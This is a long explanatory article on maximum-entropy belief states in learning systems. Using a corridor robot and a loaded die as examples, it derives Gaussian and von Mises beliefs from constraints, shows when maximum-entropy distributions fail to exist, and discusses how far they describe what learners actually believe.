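# Maximum-entropy belief states in machine learning: when constraints give Gaussian or von Mises distributions, and what that means for modelling uncertainty

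## What it means to give a learner a maximum-entropy belief

A system that learns from data usually represents its uncertainty about what it is learning as a probability distribution. When the available facts do not settle which distribution to use, the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out one that agrees with them. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this principle in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) as a way to set up probabilities from partial knowledge. If the facts are the mean and variance of a number that can lie anywhere on a line, the principle gives the Gaussian, or bell curve. If they are an angle's average direction and how strongly the angle tends towards it, the principle gives the von Mises distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped round a circle.

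Gaussian and von Mises distributions are both common in machine learning. Whether the maximum-entropy rule is a good reason to use them depends on what it means to say that a learner has a maximum-entropy belief, and people use that phrase in several different ways.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts up in a straight corridor eight metres long. It does not know how far along the corridor it is or which way it is facing, and no sensor measures either directly. In its 2026 robotics lecture slides, the University of Washington calls this the fundamental problem: the state is hidden, and the robot has only a stream of actions and measurements.

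The robot's *belief state* is the probability distribution that represents its information about an unknown quantity at a given time. The term doesn't imply a mind, since even a short program that stores eight probabilities, one for each metre of corridor, has a belief state. Thrun (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, argued for building robots around explicit representations of uncertainty like this one, and conjectured that this approach would scale better to complex real-world tasks than methods that ignore the robot's uncertainty. Enßlin (2025), in *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, applies the idea to any system that processes information, whether a brain or a computer. The contents of the system's memory do not fully determine the situation it is in, so a probability distribution over the possible situations is needed to describe the remaining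 uncertainty.

A programmer can store the belief as a histogram, with a separate probability for each one-metre cell. Sprague (2022) draws robot beliefs this way in *Probabilistic Localization*, with bars of equal height for a robot that knows nothing about its location. The other common option is to treat position as a continuous number and store only the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

### Entropy, relative entropy and constraints

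*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief p over a finite list of possibilities it is the average of minus the log probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. If the robot gives each of its eight cells probability 1/8, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, the largest value that eight cells allow. Suppose a glimpse of a door then rules out every cell except numbers 2, 3 and 4, and leaves them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy falls to 0.80 nats. If the robot were certain of its cell, the entropy would be zero. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, prefers to describe entropy as the spread of probability, and calls the common textbook description of it as disorder outdated and misleading. He also interprets entropy as the lowest average log-loss that any forecaster can achieve, where log-loss is minus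 the log of the probability given to what actually happened.

For a continuous quantity, the sum becomes an integral over a probability density, and the result is called *differential entropy*. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has differential entropy ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½. If the robot's belief about its position is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of half a metre, its differential entropy is 0.73 nats. With a standard deviation of ten centimetres, it is −0.88 nats. Differential entropy can be negative because densities can exceed one. It also depends on the units. If position is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the entropy of the first belief rises from 0.73 to 5.33 nats, though the robot's knowledge is unchanged. A uniform belief about heading, which represents complete uncertainty, has differential entropy ln 2π, or 1.84 nats, if the angle is in radians.

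*Relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares one belief with another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

Relative entropy is zero when the two beliefs are identical and positive otherwise. In Enßlin's coin-toss example, Bob gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, while Alice knows that the coin shows heads. Moving from Bob's belief to Alice's is a gain of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is one bit. When the robot moves from equal probabilities on eight cells to probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three of them, the gain is 2.08 − 0.80 = 1.28 nats. Swapping the robot's two beliefs makes the relative entropy infinite, because the narrower belief gives probability zero to five cells that have positive probability under the wider one.

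Enßlin points out that relative entropy does not measure whether a change of belief is an improvement. If Alice lies and convinces Bob that the coin shows tails, the relative entropy between his new belief and his old one is still one bit. Entropy also does not distinguish right from wrong beliefs. It is zero for a robot that is certain which cell it is in, whether or not the robot is right.

Relative entropy stays the same when the units change. The relative entropy of the half-metre Gaussian from an even spread over the whole corridor is 1.35 nats in both metres and centimetres. The even spread is the *reference measure* here, the starting weighting of possibilities relative to which one measures entropy. Strimmer notes that maximising ordinary entropy is the same as minimising relative entropy from a uniform reference.

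A *constraint* is a condition that the belief must satisfy. Usually it fixes the expected value of some function of the unknown. The robot's belief of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over cells 2, 3 and 4 satisfies the constraint that the expected cell number is 2.4, since 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4. So does a belief of 0.6 on cell 2 and 0.4 on cell 3. For a continuous position, the natural constraints fix the mean and variance, and for a heading, they fix the expected cosine and sine of the angle.

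Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, allowed any "testable" information as a constraint, not only averages. Information is testable if there is a procedure for determining whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, it is testable that a parameter is less than 6, or that it has at least a 90 per cent probability of exceeding 10. Jaynes's example of untestable information is a report that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the parameter might be greater than 100. The report might well be relevant, if Jones is a shrewd judge, but nobody knows how to check a distribution against it.

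### The principle

Jaynes's principle is to choose, from all the distributions that satisfy the constraints expressing what you know, the one with the largest entropy. When the quantity is continuous, or some possibilities deserve more weight than others from the start, the general version is to choose the one of these distributions with the smallest relative entropy from a reference measure.

Suppose the robot in the corridor knows only that it is in cell 2, 3 or 4 and that its expected cell number is 2.4. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on cells 2 and 3 have an entropy of 0.673 nats, while 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three cells have 0.802. The maximum-entropy belief has probabilities of about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, with an entropy of 0.807 nats. It has an exponential form, in which the probability falls by the same factor from each cell to the next. Its entropy is only slightly higher than that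 of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 because entropy changes little near its maximum. If the robot had not ruled out the other five cells, the same expected value would have produced a different belief, with some probability in all eight.

### An explicit assumption about learning systems

Jaynes was writing about scientists and engineers with partial information, and the extension to learning machines is seldom spelled out. *Thermodynamically Optimal Regularization under Information-Geometric Constraints* (Caraffa, 2026) makes it explicit. The second of its three assumptions is that maximum-entropy distributions, subject to known constraints, model the belief states of a learning system. Caraffa uses the three assumptions to derive a theorem about regularisation, the family of techniques that keep a model from fitting noise.

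Caraffa presents the assumptions as "explicit modeling choices", not theorems, and the results hold only for a reader who accepts them. *Dissipative Learning* (Caraffa, 2026), a longer companion paper from the same month, repeats this in a box on the "epistemic status" of each claim. It also gives Jaynes's motivation, that the maximum-entropy distribution makes the fewest additional assumptions. Constraints on the mean and variance then give Gaussian beliefs about position, and a constraint on the circular mean gives von Mises beliefs about phase, so four numbers describe the whole belief state.

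Caraffa, who makes this assumption elsewhere, treats it as optional. *A Transport-Based Geometry of Belief-Cost* (Caraffa, July 2026) defines a belief as any suitably smooth density with finite spread. The Gaussian is one case among many, and the learner's belief is whatever Bayes's theorem gives from the data.

### Three things the assumption could mean

Someone who says that maximum-entropy distributions model a learner's beliefs might mean that the learner should have those beliefs, that the distributions are a convenient choice, or that they describe the beliefs the learner actually has.

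For Jaynes, the maximum-entropy distribution is what one *ought* to believe given only the constraints. He called it "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information" in 1957, and the most "honest" description of a state of knowledge in *Prior Probabilities*. If observed frequencies keep disagreeing with the distribution, he concludes that someone left out a constraint, not that the principle is wrong. This normative reading needs an argument that entropy is the right quantity to maximise, and Jaynes and later writers offered several.

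On the convenience reading, which is much less demanding, the distribution belongs to the person building the model, who needs some distribution and would like a tractable, well-established one. Strimmer recommends the maximum-entropy families as a "principled default" when one knows only certain expected values and assumes no further structure. Practice is often more casual. In lecture notes on robot localisation, Clark (2011) tells students at Princeton that "we typically use a Gaussian" for the state of the robot, and the next thing they need is its variance. A Gaussian takes two numbers to store, while a histogram of the corridor at centimetre resolution takes eight hundred. On this reading, the choice of distribution is judged by whether the robot gets down the corridor.

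On the descriptive reading, a trained system really does hold beliefs of this shape. This is an empirical claim that could be checked by looking at the system's internal state or its outputs. Caraffa does not officially make it, and *Dissipative Learning* disclaims both empirical benchmarks and any claim that real algorithms follow the theory's idealised paths. But some of the wording suggests it. In one summary of the argument, Caraffa writes that belief states "are" Gaussian or von Mises. Elsewhere Caraffa notes that a successful training method for image models pushes their internal representations towards a standard Gaussian, and counts this as a sign that the assumption is on the right track. Caraffa is more guarded in the shorter January paper, conceding that simple maximum-entropy distributions may not always approximate the beliefs of deep networks well.

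The three readings can lead to different answers in the same case. If a corridor has identical doors at cells 2 and 6, a robot that sees a door stores a histogram with half its probability at each of those cells. A programmer copies out only the mean, 4, and the variance, also 4, and gives them to a colleague who knows nothing else about the corridor. If Jaynes's norm is sound, the colleague may well be right to adopt a Gaussian centred on cell 4. Whether that Gaussian is good enough to steer by depends on the task. It is a false description of what is in the robot's memory, because the stored histogram gives cell 4 no probability.

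### What the belief is about

The robot's position and heading are hidden states of the world. A learner can also hold beliefs about its next observation, about the parameters of its own model, and about a label. All of these beliefs are probability distributions, but they behave differently.

A belief about a hidden state also gives a prediction for the next observation. The robot is about to measure its distance to the end wall with a laser whose readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If its belief about its position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, its belief about the reading has a standard deviation of 0.54 metres, because the variances add. Jaynes makes the same kind of prediction in an example about a crystal. An impurity atom sits at one of many sites, and we know only that a certain cosine of its position has averaged 0.3 in past cases. He uses the maximum-entropy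 belief about the site to compute the chance that the crystal reflects a neutron, which in his example varies with the atom's position. The answer is 0.48, against 0.50 if all sites were equally likely. A constraint this weak barely shifts the prediction, but an average of 0.95 would have lowered it to 0.09.

Beliefs about parameters can become very narrow while beliefs about observations stay wide. If the robot takes a thousand laser readings from a surveyed spot, the laser's average error, a parameter, can be estimated to within about 6 millimetres, but new readings will still scatter by 20 centimetres. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, which may number in the billions, and a belief about them is a distribution over all the settings that remain plausible given the data.

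If the robot's camera must classify a door as office, kitchen or lift, the belief is a table of three probabilities. With no constraints, the maximum-entropy belief gives each label a probability of one third, which has an entropy of 1.10 nats. A Gaussian cannot describe this belief because the labels have no average.

The same symbols can stand for different kinds of belief, so it helps to check which one a writer means. *Dissipative Learning* introduces beliefs as distributions over a model's parameters, but it also lists the weights of an image network as its "current beliefs" and describes the same kind of network as forming beliefs about the visible regions of a picture. In the July paper, the belief is about the state of the world outside the machine. A result about one kind of belief does not automatically hold for the others. Even if the uncertainty about a network's weights is exactly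 Gaussian, the resulting uncertainty about its output generally is not, because the output depends on the weights nonlinearly.

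## How constraints produce an exponential family

In the corridor example, a constraint on the expected cell number produced a belief in which each probability was about 0.35 times the one before. When constraints fix the expected values of some functions, the logarithm of the maximum-entropy belief is a weighted sum of those functions plus a constant. Statisticians call a set of distributions of this form an *exponential family*. The Gaussian and von Mises distributions each form such a family.

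The standard worked example is a loaded die, which Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* takes from Jaynes's 1962 Brandeis lectures. Someone has tossed a die N times and tells us only that the average number of spots was 4.5, when an honest die would average about 3.5. Jaynes asked what probability we should give each face on the next toss. Many probability distributions have an expected value of 4.5. For example, CWI's lecture slides *Maximum Entropy* give a die that lands on four half the time and on five the other half.

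### Deriving the exponential form

Suppose the unknown x has a finite list of possible values, and we want the functions f₁, …, fₘ to have expected values F₁, …, Fₘ. For the die there is one function, f(x) = x, with F = 4.5. The probabilities must also add up to one. Lagrange's method adds each of these conditions to the entropy with its own weight, and then looks for the point at which a small change in any probability leaves the total unchanged. The total is

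L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + λ₀ [Σ p(x) − 1] + Σᵢ λᵢ [Σ p(x) fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ]

If we change a single probability p(x) slightly, L changes at the rate

−ln p(x) − 1 + λ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(x)

and at the maximum this rate must be zero for every x. The part −ln p(x) − 1 is the rate at which entropy rises as p(x) grows, so extra probability raises entropy more when it goes to an unlikely outcome. If the only condition is that the probabilities add up to one, this rate has to be the same for every outcome, and all the probabilities are equal. Constraints on expected values allow the rate to vary between outcomes, but only as a weighted sum of the functions fᵢ.

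Setting the rate to zero and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = exp[λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)] / Z

Z(λ₁, …, λₘ) = Σ exp[λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)]

The weights λ₁, …, λₘ are the *multipliers*. Z, which physicists call the partition function, is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It replaces λ₀, which affected only the overall scale. Exponentials are always positive, so we don't need a separate condition to rule out negative probabilities. One of the main claims of *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* was that physicists' rules for calculating with Z follow directly from maximising entropy.

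With a reference measure r(x) instead of equal weights, the same steps give r(x) exp[λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)] / Z, where r(x) also multiplies each term in the sum for Z. For a continuous unknown, integrals replace the sums.

The derivatives of ln Z connect the multipliers to the constraints. Differentiating ln Z with respect to λᵢ brings down a factor fᵢ(x) in each term of the sum and divides by Z, so the result is the expected value of fᵢ:

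∂ ln Z / ∂λᵢ = Σ fᵢ(x) p(x) = Fᵢ

There is one such equation for each constraint and one multiplier for each equation. For the die, Z = e^λ + e^2λ + … + e^6λ, and we need the λ at which the derivative of ln Z is 4.5. It is λ = 0.371, which makes Z = 26.66. Each face is then e^0.371, or 1.449, times as probable as the face with one spot fewer:

| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
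| Probability | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |

This belief has an entropy of 1.614 nats, compared with 1.792 for a fair die. For the impurity atom in Jaynes's crystal, the same steps give a belief proportional to exp[λ cos(kx)] with λ = 0.63.

### Why no other belief does better

The derivation so far finds a point where the slope is zero, but that point might not be the maximum. For a continuous unknown, it also differentiates with respect to a whole function, which needs justification. A short argument using relative entropy avoids both problems. Strimmer recommends it for teaching because it needs no constrained optimisation. The CWI slides describe it as correct but strange, because it starts by assuming the answer.

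Let p\* be a belief of exponential form that satisfies the constraints, and let q be any other belief that satisfies them. The logarithm of p\*(x) is Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(x) − ln Z. Its average depends only on the expected values of the fᵢ, and these are the same under q as under p\*. So

Σ q(x) ln p\*(x) = Σ p\*(x) ln p\*(x) = −H(p\*)

Putting this into the definition of relative entropy gives

D(q‖p\*) = Σ q(x) ln q(x) − Σ q(x) ln p\*(x) = H(p\*) − H(q)

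Relative entropy is positive unless the two beliefs are identical. Every other belief that satisfies the constraints therefore has lower entropy than p\*, and the shortfall is its relative entropy from p\*. The die that lands only on fours and fives has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is below the maximum by 0.920 nats, its relative entropy from the maximum-entropy belief. With a reference measure r, the corresponding identity is D(q‖r) = D(p\*‖r) + D(q‖p\*), so p\* is the permitted belief closest to r in relative entropy.

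The argument proves that a belief of exponential form has maximum entropy if it satisfies the constraints, but not that such a belief exists. *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* (Ishwar and Moulin, 2005) proves the same result for constraints that put upper bounds on expected values. It also proves that if a maximum exists, it has exponential form under mild technical conditions.

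### Calculating the multipliers

For the die, trial and error would find λ quickly. With several constraints, the usual approach is to minimise the function

ψ(λ) = ln Z(λ) − Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ

The slope of ψ with respect to λᵢ is the expected value of fᵢ under the current belief minus the required value Fᵢ, so the slopes are all zero exactly when the constraints hold. The second derivatives of ψ are the variances and covariances of the functions fᵢ under the same belief. Because variances cannot be negative, ψ never curves downwards, and it has at most one lowest point provided that no weighted sum of the functions is constant. At the lowest point, ψ equals the entropy of the maximum-entropy belief.

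Newton's method fits a parabola to the bowl at the current multipliers and jumps to the bottom of the parabola:

new λ = λ + C⁻¹ (F − current expected values)

Here C is the matrix of variances and covariances, which for the die is a single variance. At λ = 0 the die is fair, with mean 3.5 and variance 2.917, so the first step adds 1/2.917 and gives λ = 0.343. The mean is now 4.434 and the variance 2.375, and the second step gives λ = 0.3706. The third step gives λ = 0.3710, which is correct to four decimal places.

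In a Leiden University thesis, *Cosmological field analysis with the principle of maximum entropy*, Prins (2025) compared two ways of finding the multipliers. Solving the equations for them directly failed because the equations were complicated. Minimising Z exp(−Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ), whose logarithm is ψ, was fast and reliable. The main remaining difficulty was that the integrals could only be approximated numerically, which made it hard to use many constraints.

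The constraints can also make the calculation unstable. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, and its average cube is s, then its average fourth power must be at least s² + 1. *MESSY Estimation* (2023) gives an example with s = −2.10 and an average fourth power of 5.42, just above the minimum of 5.41. At the minimum, x takes only two values, so x² is a linear function of x and C has no inverse. Close to the minimum, small numerical errors produce large errors in the multipliers.

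The multipliers also measure how much each constraint matters. If we require a slightly higher expected value, the maximum entropy falls at a rate equal to the multiplier. Raising the die's required mean from 4.5 to 4.6 lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.04 nats. Jaynes points out that a redundant constraint gets a multiplier of zero. The maximum-entropy die has an average squared number of spots of 22.55, so adding that figure as a constraint would not change the belief. An average square of 20.5 would force all the probability onto fours and fives, because no other distribution with mean 4.5 has an average square that low. Newton's method would push the multipliers towards infinity as it approached this distribution.

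### The same answer as maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a model to data, chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose we have decided on the exponential family built from f₁, …, fₘ and have n independent observations. The log probability of the data, divided by n, is

Σᵢ λᵢ (observed average of fᵢ) − ln Z(λ)

This is −ψ(λ), with the observed averages in place of the required expected values. Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same calculation as finding the maximum-entropy multipliers when each expected value is set equal to the corresponding observed average. Whether that step is justified is disputed. For a die that averaged 4.5 over 10,000 tosses, both methods give λ = 0.371.

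The data enter the formula only through the averages of the fᵢ, so a learner fitting such a family can store a few running averages and discard the observations. With some caveats, exponential families are the only models for which a fixed-length summary is enough, however much data arrives. According to the CWI slides, this is the underlying reason people use exponential families so often, but it does not necessarily make them good models of reality.

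The two methods agree only within the family. Maximum likelihood takes the family as given, while maximum entropy derives it from the choice of constraints, and neither checks it against the data. If the 10,000 tosses were really 5,000 fours and 5,000 fives, both methods would still give a probability of 0.347 to a six, which never came up. Their average log-loss would be 1.614 nats per toss, compared with 0.693 for someone who knew the true probabilities. Anyone with the full record of tosses would reject the family at once, but someone who knew only the average would have no basis for doing so, which is why the slides describe the maximum-entropy answer as a "first rather wild guess".

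### Four common cases

Many familiar distributions are maximum-entropy distributions under simple constraints. Prins lists the four below, among others, with their multipliers. All four use a reference measure that is uniform in length or angle.

| Range of the unknown | Known facts | Family | Density proportional to | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a to b | None | Uniform | 1 | None |
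| Zero upwards | Mean t | Exponential | exp(−x/t) | −1/t on x |
| Whole real line | Mean μ, variance σ² | Gaussian | exp[−(x−μ)²/2σ²] | μ/σ² on x, −1/(2σ²) on x² |
| Angles round a circle | Expected cosine and sine | von Mises | exp[κ cos(θ−μ)] | κ cos μ on cos θ, κ sin μ on sin θ |

The maximum-entropy distribution depends on the range of the unknown as well as on the expected values. If the unknown must be positive, a known mean gives an exponential distribution. If it must lie between two limits, such as the walls on either side of the robot, a known mean gives an exponential curve cut off at both ends, which is flat if the mean is halfway between the limits.

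### When there is no answer

Some constraints are impossible to satisfy. For example, no distribution can have a mean of both 0 and 1, and a standard six-sided die cannot average 7. In such cases the equations for the multipliers have no solution, which Jaynes thought was how the method ought to behave.

A maximum-entropy distribution can also fail to exist when the constraints are consistent but too weak. Suppose we know only that a number on the real line has mean 0. Prins considers a uniform belief from −a to a, which satisfies this constraint and has entropy ln 2a. The entropy grows without limit as a increases, so there is no maximum. The exponential form exp(λx) can't be normalised either, because its integral over the line is infinite for every λ. *Information functionals and the notion of (un)certainty* (2007) states that constraints on average powers of x always give a unique maximum-entropy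 density on a finite interval, but that on the whole line there is none if we constrain nothing or only the mean. A Gaussian belief therefore needs a known variance as well as a known mean.

After we add a constraint, a maximum-entropy belief may no longer exist. Suppose we know the mean, the variance and the *skewness*, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The exponential form is then exp(λ₁x + λ₂x² + λ₃x³). Unless λ₃ is zero, the cubic term grows without limit in one direction and the integral is infinite. If λ₃ is zero, the belief is Gaussian and has zero skewness. So no belief of this form has nonzero skewness.

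When the mean, variance and a nonzero skewness are fixed, the entropy cannot exceed that of the Gaussian with the same variance, which is 1.419 nats for a variance of 1. Beliefs that meet the constraints can come as close to this limit as we like. To get a skewness of 1, we can take a near-Gaussian and move one millionth of the probability to a small lump 100 standard deviations away. The lump adds a millionth of 100³, which is 1, to the average cube, but only 0.01 to the variance. The rest of the belief has to be slightly narrower to compensate, and the entropy is about 1.414 nats. Moving a billionth of the probability to 1,000 standard deviations gets closer still, but no belief with this skewness reaches the limit, so no maximum-entropy belief exists. Neumaier and Westra (2011), in *Classical and quantum mechanics via Lie algebras*, use this failure and the one with a mean alone as evidence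 that the maximum-entropy principle is unreliable as a general-purpose tool.

Positive quantities can have the same problem. *Maximum entropy and integer partitions* (2020) describes cases where the entropy has a least upper bound that no density reaches. For example, the time a robot waits for a lift might have a mean of one minute and a standard deviation of a minute and a half. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Adding a negative multiplier on x² makes the standard deviation smaller than the mean, and adding a positive one makes the integral of the density infinite. So no maximum-entropy belief has the required mean and standard deviation.

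If we also fix the average fourth power, a negative multiplier on x⁴ can keep the total finite, and a maximum-entropy distribution then exists for nearly all possible combinations of mean, variance, skewness and fourth power. *Kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviation in standard deviations, is 3 for a Gaussian. *Numerical simulation of rarefied supersonic flows using a fourth-order maximum-entropy moment method* (2024) describes the exceptions, which Michael Junk identified. They lie on the line where the skewness is zero and the kurtosis is above 3, which includes any symmetric belief about sensor error that allows for more outliers than a Gaussian. Near the line a solution exists, but its average fifth power grows towards infinity as the moments approach the line, so gas simulations that use the method have to limit it artificially. *A gallery of maximum-entropy distributions*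 (2024) finds a similar gap in three dimensions, with the Gaussian at its lower end.

A programmer who wants a richer belief than a Gaussian can't always get one by adding another measured moment as a constraint, because a maximum-entropy distribution may not exist. The Gaussian is a common choice partly because constraints on the mean and variance give a maximum-entropy distribution for any positive variance.

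### The triviality objection

Any density can be a maximum-entropy distribution if we are free to choose the constraints. Let g be a density with two peaks, such as the belief of a robot that has seen one of two identical doors. Take ln g(x) as the constrained function, and require its expected value to be what it is under g itself, which is −H(g). For any belief q that meets this constraint,

H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) ≤ −Σ q(x) ln g(x) = H(g)

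with an integral instead of a sum for a continuous position. The inequality holds because D(q‖g) cannot be negative. So g maximises entropy, and the proof used no facts about g.

Prins's table of maximum-entropy distributions includes the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. It is the maximum-entropy distribution when the average of ln(1 + x²) is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. The Cauchy density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), so this is equivalent to a constraint on the average of the density's own logarithm, although it may not look like one. People rarely measure the average of ln(1 + x²) unless they already have a Cauchy distribution in mind.

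Shalizi adds that the trick produces the right density but generally not the right family. If the measured average of ln(1 + x²) were 0.386 instead, the constraint would give a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which has a finite variance and much thinner tails than a Cauchy distribution. Someone who assumed the data were Cauchy would instead look for a narrower Cauchy distribution.

The objection applies directly to the idea that maximum-entropy distributions describe what learners believe. If someone may choose the constraints after looking at the belief, every learner whose belief has a density and a finite entropy fits the description. Caraffa's version is more restrictive because it specifies the constraints, and that choice of constraints excludes the robot whose belief has a peak at each door. Maximising entropy does nothing to support the claim that a learner's information about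 position consists only of a mean and a variance, so that claim needs its own defence.

In physics, the physical situation can determine which quantity to constrain, so the physicist doesn't have to guess. Shalizi gives the standard example of a small system that exchanges energy with a much larger environment, where the total energy is fixed. The probability of a state of the small system is proportional to the number of environment states compatible with the remaining energy. The logarithm of that number is very nearly linear in the small system's energy, because that energy is a tiny share of the total. The result is an exponential family with energy in the exponent.

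A data analyst usually has no such conserved quantity but has all the individual measurements, and so can constrain too much as well as too little. Neumaier and Westra point out that if we constrain every average power of x to match a finite sample, the maximum-entropy belief puts all its probability on the sampled values, in the proportions observed. The analyst therefore has to choose which averages to constrain, and maximising entropy does not settle that choice. Neumaier and Westra conclude that the method is reliable only when the constrained averages are the ones that summarise the data fully under the true model, which is difficult to know in advance.

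Prins tried skewness and kurtosis as constraints for maps of simulated matter in the universe. The resulting distributions described the maps badly because matter in the simulations has a long tail of very dense regions. Prins concluded that a maximum-entropy density is useful only with the right constraints.

Jaynes attributed failed maximum-entropy predictions to missing constraints. If any constraint were allowed, no evidence could count against the principle, because constraining the average logarithm of the observed distribution always reproduces that distribution. His main historical example avoids this problem. Around 1900, Gibbs's method, which maximises entropy for a given average energy, predicted the wrong heat capacities, and real systems always had less entropy than it predicted. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels. Planck found this for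 radiation, Einstein and Debye for solids, and Bohr for single atoms, so there was evidence for it beyond the measurements it had to explain.

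## Mean and variance on the real line: the Gaussian

Suppose a learner knows the mean μ and the variance σ² of a number x that can lie anywhere on the real line, and knows nothing else about it. These two facts fix the expected values of x and of x², because the expected value of x² is μ² + σ². The maximum-entropy belief therefore has the form

p(x) = exp(λ₁x + λ₂x²) / Z

The multiplier λ₂ must be negative, or the integral over the line would be infinite. Completing the square turns the exponent into λ₂(x − c)² plus a constant, where c = −λ₁/(2λ₂). So the belief is a symmetric hump around c, and its width depends only on λ₂. Its mean is μ and its variance σ² when λ₁ = μ/σ² and λ₂ = −1/(2σ²), which gives the Gaussian:

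p(x) = exp[−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)] / √(2πσ²)

Minus the logarithm of this density is ½ ln(2πσ²) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²). Its average is ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½, the Gaussian's own entropy, under every belief with mean μ and variance σ², so by the relative-entropy argument all the others have less. (The same fact means that a Gaussian forecaster has the same average log-loss whichever of these distributions is true, which is the seed of a worst-case argument for maximum entropy.)

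The table compares the Gaussian with three other beliefs of variance 1. The Laplace distribution is two exponential curves back to back. The Student-t is a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian, and its degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy they are.

| Belief with variance 1 | Entropy (nats) | Shortfall from the Gaussian | Probability beyond 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
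| Gaussian | 1.419 | 0 | 0.006% |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 1.372 | 0.047 | 0.36% |
| Laplace | 1.347 | 0.072 | 0.35% |
| Uniform | 1.243 | 0.176 | 0 |

Entropy is not very sensitive to the tails. The Student-t gives extreme values 56 times the probability that the Gaussian does, but its entropy is only 0.047 nats lower, so maximum entropy selects the Gaussian by a small margin.

### Several unknowns at once

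With m unknown numbers, the facts are the m means and a covariance matrix C, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The constrained functions are now each xᵢ and each product xᵢxⱼ, so the exponent is again quadratic:

p(x) = exp[−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)] / √((2π)ᵐ |C|)

Here |C| is the determinant of C. The entropy is ½ ln[(2πe)ᵐ |C|], and any other density with this mean and covariance has strictly lower entropy (*Statistical tests based on Renyi entropy estimation*, 2025). The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Multivariate normal distribution maximizes differential entropy for fixed covariance* uses the relative-entropy argument and fixes only the covariance, because shifting a distribution does not change its entropy.

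If the constraints don't specify a covariance, the maximum-entropy belief makes the two quantities independent. Suppose a robot is unsure of its own position and of a door's position on its map, each with a variance of 1. The independent belief has an entropy of 2.84 nats. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the robot mapped the door from its own mistaken position, the entropy is 2.33 nats. The difference matters when the robot has to drive through the door, because the distance between them has a standard deviation of 0.63 under the correlated belief and 1.41 under the independent one.

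A full covariance matrix is often too big to store. For a small neural network with a million weights, it would take about 500 billion numbers, so programmers often keep only the variances. The weights are then modelled as independent because of limited storage, and the data may not support that assumption.

### Updating with a measurement

A Gaussian belief stays Gaussian when the learner conditions on a measurement whose error is also Gaussian. The rule is simplest in terms of *precision*, τ, which is one divided by the variance. Caraffa (2026), in *BEDS*, writes it as follows for a belief with mean μ and precision τ, and an observation D with precision τ_D:

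new precision = τ + τ_D

new mean = (τμ + τ_D D) / (τ + τ_D)

Precisions add, and the new mean is an average of the old mean and the observation, weighted by precision.

Suppose the robot's belief about its position along the corridor has a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so the belief's precision is 4. The robot's laser has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so its precision is 25. A reading puts the robot at 3.4 metres. The updated belief has a precision of 29, or a standard deviation of 0.19 metres, and a mean of 3.34 metres.

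Now suppose somebody walks in front of the laser, and the reading puts the robot at 7 metres instead. Under the robot's belief, a reading at least this far from 3 metres had a probability of about one in ten trillion. The new mean is 6.45 metres, but the standard deviation is again 0.19 metres, so the robot is exactly as sure of its position as it was after the plausible reading.

Conditioning multiplies the belief by the probability of the observation D given each x, so the exponents add. The observation contributes −τ_D(D − x)²/2. In the expansion, D does not appear in the x² term, so the observation changes the multiplier on x² by −τ_D/2 whatever the value of D. Even a surprising observation therefore cannot widen the belief, although it can shift the mean.

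The entropy also falls by the same amount for both readings, ½ ln(1 + τ_D/τ), or 0.99 nats. The new belief's relative entropy from the old one does reflect the surprise, at 0.80 nats after the first reading and 24.3 after the second. But neither number shows that the second update made the belief much worse. Enßlin proposes a measure that would, the *achieved information gain*, which compares how far the old and new beliefs each are from an ideal one. When the true value is certain, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old density at that value. If the robot is really at 3 metres, the second reading's achieved gain is −171 nats.

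Caraffa's scheme also includes forgetting, with precision decaying at a constant rate between observations. This lets a robot recover sooner from a bad reading, but the rate of decay does not depend on whether the readings conflict.

### What a Gaussian commits a learner to

The mean and variance determine a Gaussian. It has a single peak at the mean and is symmetric about it, so a learner who adopts one gives equal probability to errors in both directions. Its density is positive everywhere, so a robot whose belief is centred half a metre from the end wall, with a standard deviation of half a metre, assigns 16 per cent probability to being behind the wall.

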